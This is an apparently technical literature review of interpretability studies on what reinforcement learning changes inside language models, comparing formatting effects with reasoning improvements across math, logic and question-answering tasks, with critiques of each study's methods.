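$$\text{Score}_k=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\mathcal G}\left[f_k^{(\text{RL})}(x)-f_k^{(\text{base})}(x)\right].$$

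For each of five sets of questions, one study kept the features that scored more than 20% of the maximum. Some pairs of sets shared over 80% of their kept features. Fifty features passed the threshold in all five sets for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers then set these features to zero in the RL-trained model, and separately fixed them at a high value in the base model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The researchers had not used the last two sets of questions to find the features.

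| Questions | Qwen3-4B, zeroed after RL | Qwen3-4B, amplified in base | Qwen2.5-7B, zeroed after RL | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ (science) | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
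| LogiQA (logic) | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

These effects look large and consistent, but almost any disturbance would move accuracy in the same directions, because the researchers chose questions that the RL-trained model gets right and the base model gets wrong. Accuracy can therefore only fall from 100% for the RL-trained model and rise from 0% for the base model. If amplifying unrelated features made the base model drop its wrong answer to a four-option question and choose another at random, it would be right a third of the time, a gain of 33 points. The gains on LogiQA, the only logic dataset, are smaller, at 23.3 and 24.0 points. Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 55.6 points on SciQ is harder to explain this way. The paper doesn't report repeating the interventions with random features, which would show how much of the effect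 is specific to the selected ones.

The analysis used only questions that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, which can also make a model seem to have generalised when it has not. Across all of CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.1% after reinforcement learning, so more answers went from right to wrong than the reverse. Testing the interventions on every question would show how many correct answers they make wrong.

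Qwen3-4B-Base improved on CommonsenseQA from 20.1% to 50.5%, but its starting score was no better than guessing. Training on math is unlikely to teach a model facts about everyday life, but it could more easily help the model connect facts it has already learned to the listed options. That would also explain why Qwen2.5-7B, which could already answer most of the questions, did not improve.

The questions may not have involved forking tokens. The researchers used a standard testing program that, by default, scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, without letting the model write out its reasoning.

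### Reading one model through a crosscoder

The feature scores depend on measuring the base and RL-trained models separately. A crosscoder multiplies each model's activity by a separate set of weights and adds the results to get one activation per feature. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that separate measurement is a problem when the two models have nearly the same activity, because training then determines the sum of their two sets of weights but barely affects the difference, which stays close to its random starting value.

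Let $W_R$ and $W_B$ be the weights for the RL-trained and base models, and $h_R$ and $h_B$ their activity on the same token. Before the crosscoder sets small values to zero, the measured change is

$$W_Rh_R-W_Bh_B=\tfrac12(W_R+W_B)(h_R-h_B)+\tfrac12(W_R-W_B)(h_R+h_B).$$

The first term measures the real change in the model. The second multiplies the difference in weights, which is poorly determined, by the sum of the two activities. If the activities differ by 10% of their length, their sum is about 20 times as long as their difference, so even a small error in the weights can matter. In the models that Yu and colleagues studied, where the activities differed by 7% to 12%, the random part was as large as the meaningful part.

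The same error could make different subjects look alike. Activity on science questions and on commonsense questions has much in common, so the second term would raise many of the same features on both. This may explain some of the 80% overlap in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, although that paper used different models and a different crosscoder, and the size of the error there is unknown.

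Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same model's activity in both places, so the difference in weights cancels. They mainly study on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores every token. One teacher, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, is an RL-trained version of the student's starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the comparison also shows what reinforcement learning changed.

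The RL-trained teacher had no new features, but it used some existing ones at different rates than the starting model did. On the same text, a feature for "wait" was active 34% less often, one for "so" and "therefore" 36% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" 52% more often. The researchers picked these features because distillation from this teacher changed them a lot. Features for such words made up 0.4% of all features but 12% of the 50 that distillation changed most.

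This result is unusually close to a before-and-after comparison at forking tokens, though the researchers defined the tokens by their words, not by entropy. It doesn't show whether the model became less inclined to reconsider (a higher $c$, in Kou and colleagues' terms), more selective about when to do so (a higher $d'$), or both. The models also reasoned mainly about math, so the result can't show whether the same features changed in code or logic.

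### Changes that mostly concern formatting

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed features through training instead of comparing only the first and last models. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, pools activity from the base model and every saved checkpoint, trains one sparse autoencoder on all of it, and then leaves the autoencoder unchanged. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every step. If $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average activation of feature $f$ at checkpoint $t$ and $T$ is the last checkpoint, its drift is

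$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0).$$

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with GRPO, using 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. The researchers measured activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. About ten of the 12,288 features accounted for most of the change. Drift was largest near the output, peaking at 0.060 in layer 27, compared with 0.013 in layer 6.

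In the generated text, the strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. The weakened features responded to the things and units in a problem and to connecting text between steps.

To test what the strengthened features do, the researchers added those features' directions to the base model. They scored its answers on strict accuracy, which requires a correct number inside the answer tag or box that training rewarded, and on lenient accuracy, which requires only the correct number.

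| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a tag or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| RL-trained | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering raised strict accuracy slightly above that of the RL-trained model, but mostly by changing how the model formatted its answers. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with a tag or box, which gives 2.5% for the base model and 20.0% with steering. If only that share had changed, the result would have been 16.5%, so about 80% of the increase came from formatting. The change in lenient accuracy could be chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (20.3% to 36.1% without steering and 25.5% to 42.2% with it). Random directions did not produce the same peak in accuracy.

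In one example, the base model correctly computed the answer, 7, but didn't put it in a tag. The RL-trained model did almost the same arithmetic and added the tag. This kind of formatting improvement transfers easily. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points but lenient accuracy by only 3. Anyone who looked only at strict accuracy would have mistaken what was mainly a transfer of format for a transfer of reasoning.

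After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. The share of answers with a tag or box rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. Formatting changed first, with about 86% of the total strengthening of features complete by step 50. Short and long training runs could therefore lead to quite different conclusions about which components RLVR strengthens.

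Showing the base model a few worked examples in the prompt raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL-trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL-trained model reached 61.4%. Showing the model what a good answer looks like therefore matched nearly all of the gain from RL on the easier problems, but just over a third of it on the harder ones.

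Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these from the RL-trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing random features had almost no effect.

The arithmetic features were also active on logical deduction problems, but removing them barely changed accuracy there. Judged by activity alone, they would have counted as shared by math and logic. The ablation suggests that the model did not depend on them for the logic problems, although this result would mean little if the model, which is small, was already close to guessing on those problems. The researchers also selected features that were prominent in math, which made an effect limited to math likely.

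These findings have two limits. The sparse autoencoder left about 52% of the variation in activity unexplained, and the method can't detect changes in that part. Measuring at the end of the prompt may also favour features that set up the style of the answer, because a head that responds to a wrong equation 500 tokens later would have nothing to respond to yet.

Even within math, the features strengthened most by two runs, one using GRPO and the other a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE, overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.28, compared with 0.61 for the features weakened most. A low overlap between math and code would be hard to interpret without the overlap between runs in the same domain as a ceiling.

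### Reinforcement learning on a logic game

Most of these experiments trained models on math. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and two other small models to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. A program can list all 5,478 legal positions in the game and the best moves in each.

Formatting alone can't explain the improvement. When forced to use the required answer template, the untrained models chose a best move in 0.4% to 8.0% of positions. After training, they did so in 27% to 76%. Accuracy was about the same on positions not seen in training, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

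The researchers then examined how the 1.5B model represented the board at the last token of the prompt. They reduced the model's activity to a two-dimensional map and calculated how well the map's main axis separated positions by a given property, with a higher $F$ meaning better separation. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the property from the full activity. Probe scores run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

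| Property | $F$ before RL | $F$ after RL | Probe before RL | Probe after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a need to block | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Which positions are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training reorganized the models' internal representations without changing what probes could read from them. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models came to rely more on information already explicit in the prompt, such as the stage of the game, and did not develop strategic ideas. Other evidence also suggests a limited understanding of the game. Accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text characters instead of described in words. When two boards were rotations or reflections of each other, the model chose matching moves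 only a little over half the time.

But the evidence that the model *uses* prompt cues more is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers measured the direction of largest variation without the map, the share explained by whose turn it was fell from 0.151 to 0.062, while the share explained by the stage of the game stayed near 0.20. The eightfold rise in the table may therefore be due in large part to the mapping method. Turn and stage also can't determine the best move on their own, because two boards with the same player to move and the same number of pieces often need different moves.

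A patching experiment located the information that decided the move in the late layers, whereas the rearrangement was clearest around layer 12. The researchers made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, then copied activity at the answer position from one board to the other. In layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the source board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. The same patch in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Activity from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in 12 cases. The model never changed which player's symbol it wrote when it was steered along the direction for whose turn it was.

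Nagar and Tan note that their measurements would miss any reasoning the model builds up while writing its answer. Forking tokens occur in the answer, so strategic features could still be present at a fork even though they were absent at the end of the prompt.

Both this study and that of Du and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The math run changed the late layers most, while the game run seemed to change the middle ones. This may not reflect a difference between math and logic, because the researchers used different autoencoders and measured change differently. Applying each method to both sets of checkpoints would show whether the difference is real.

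### Shared reasoning or shared formatting

The evidence that domains share components comes from different experiments than the evidence that reasoning improves. Shared formatting could explain much of the transfer from math to code and from GSM8K to MATH-500, as well as much of the overlap across question-answering tasks.

Formatting does not explain the noughts-and-crosses results, the gain in lenient accuracy after longer training, or the gap on MATH-500 between worked examples and reinforcement learning. These results are better evidence that training improved how models solve problems. But each involves a single domain, so none can show that the improvement used components shared with another domain.

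Shared formatting and better access to existing knowledge are currently the safer explanation for most of the cross-domain overlap, particularly after short training runs. Shared reasoning remains possible. One reason for caution is that the arithmetic features were active in both math and logic but seemed to matter only in math.

The two explanations will be especially hard to tell apart at forking tokens. Entropy is often high just after a paragraph break, and Du and colleagues found that training strengthened features for paragraph breaks and new steps. A head that helps start a new paragraph could therefore be active at forks in math, code and logic, and grow stronger with training in all three, without helping to detect mistakes. Matching on function and comparing with high-entropy control sites would help identify such a head. Comparing two texts with the same layout, only one of which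 contains a mistake, would also help, because a formatting component should respond the same way to both.

### What each study covers

The table also includes the most relevant studies from earlier sections. "Partly" means the researchers measured at positions related to forks but did not select those positions by entropy.

| Study | Compares before and after RL | Measures at forking tokens | Domains |
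|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | No | No, adds up whole answers | Math, code, science, common sense |
| *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* | Yes | No, final token | Trained on math, tested on other questions, including logic |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Partly, features for words such as "wait" | Math |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | No, end of the prompt | Math, with one ablation on logic |
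| Nagar and Tan | Yes | No, end of the prompt | Logic |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | No, opening of the answer | Math |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No, every position | Math |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Yes | Partly, where two models' predictions differ | Math |
| Yan and colleagues | No | Partly, first token of each paragraph | Math, code, logic |
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* | No | No | Math, code, logic |

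No published study appears to have compared model components at forking tokens before and after RLVR across math, code and logic. The two studies in the table that cover all three domains did not compare models before and after training, and those that made this comparison trained on only one domain.

The comparison by Yu and colleagues would be the easiest to extend. The starting model, its RL-trained version and a method for measuring features in both already exist, so researchers could run the same measurement on code and logic traces without training another language model. If the "wait" feature also became about a third less active on those traces, that would be evidence that reinforcement learning in one domain changes a feature that the others use too. Researchers would still need separate training runs on code and logic to find out whether training in those domains changes the same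 feature.
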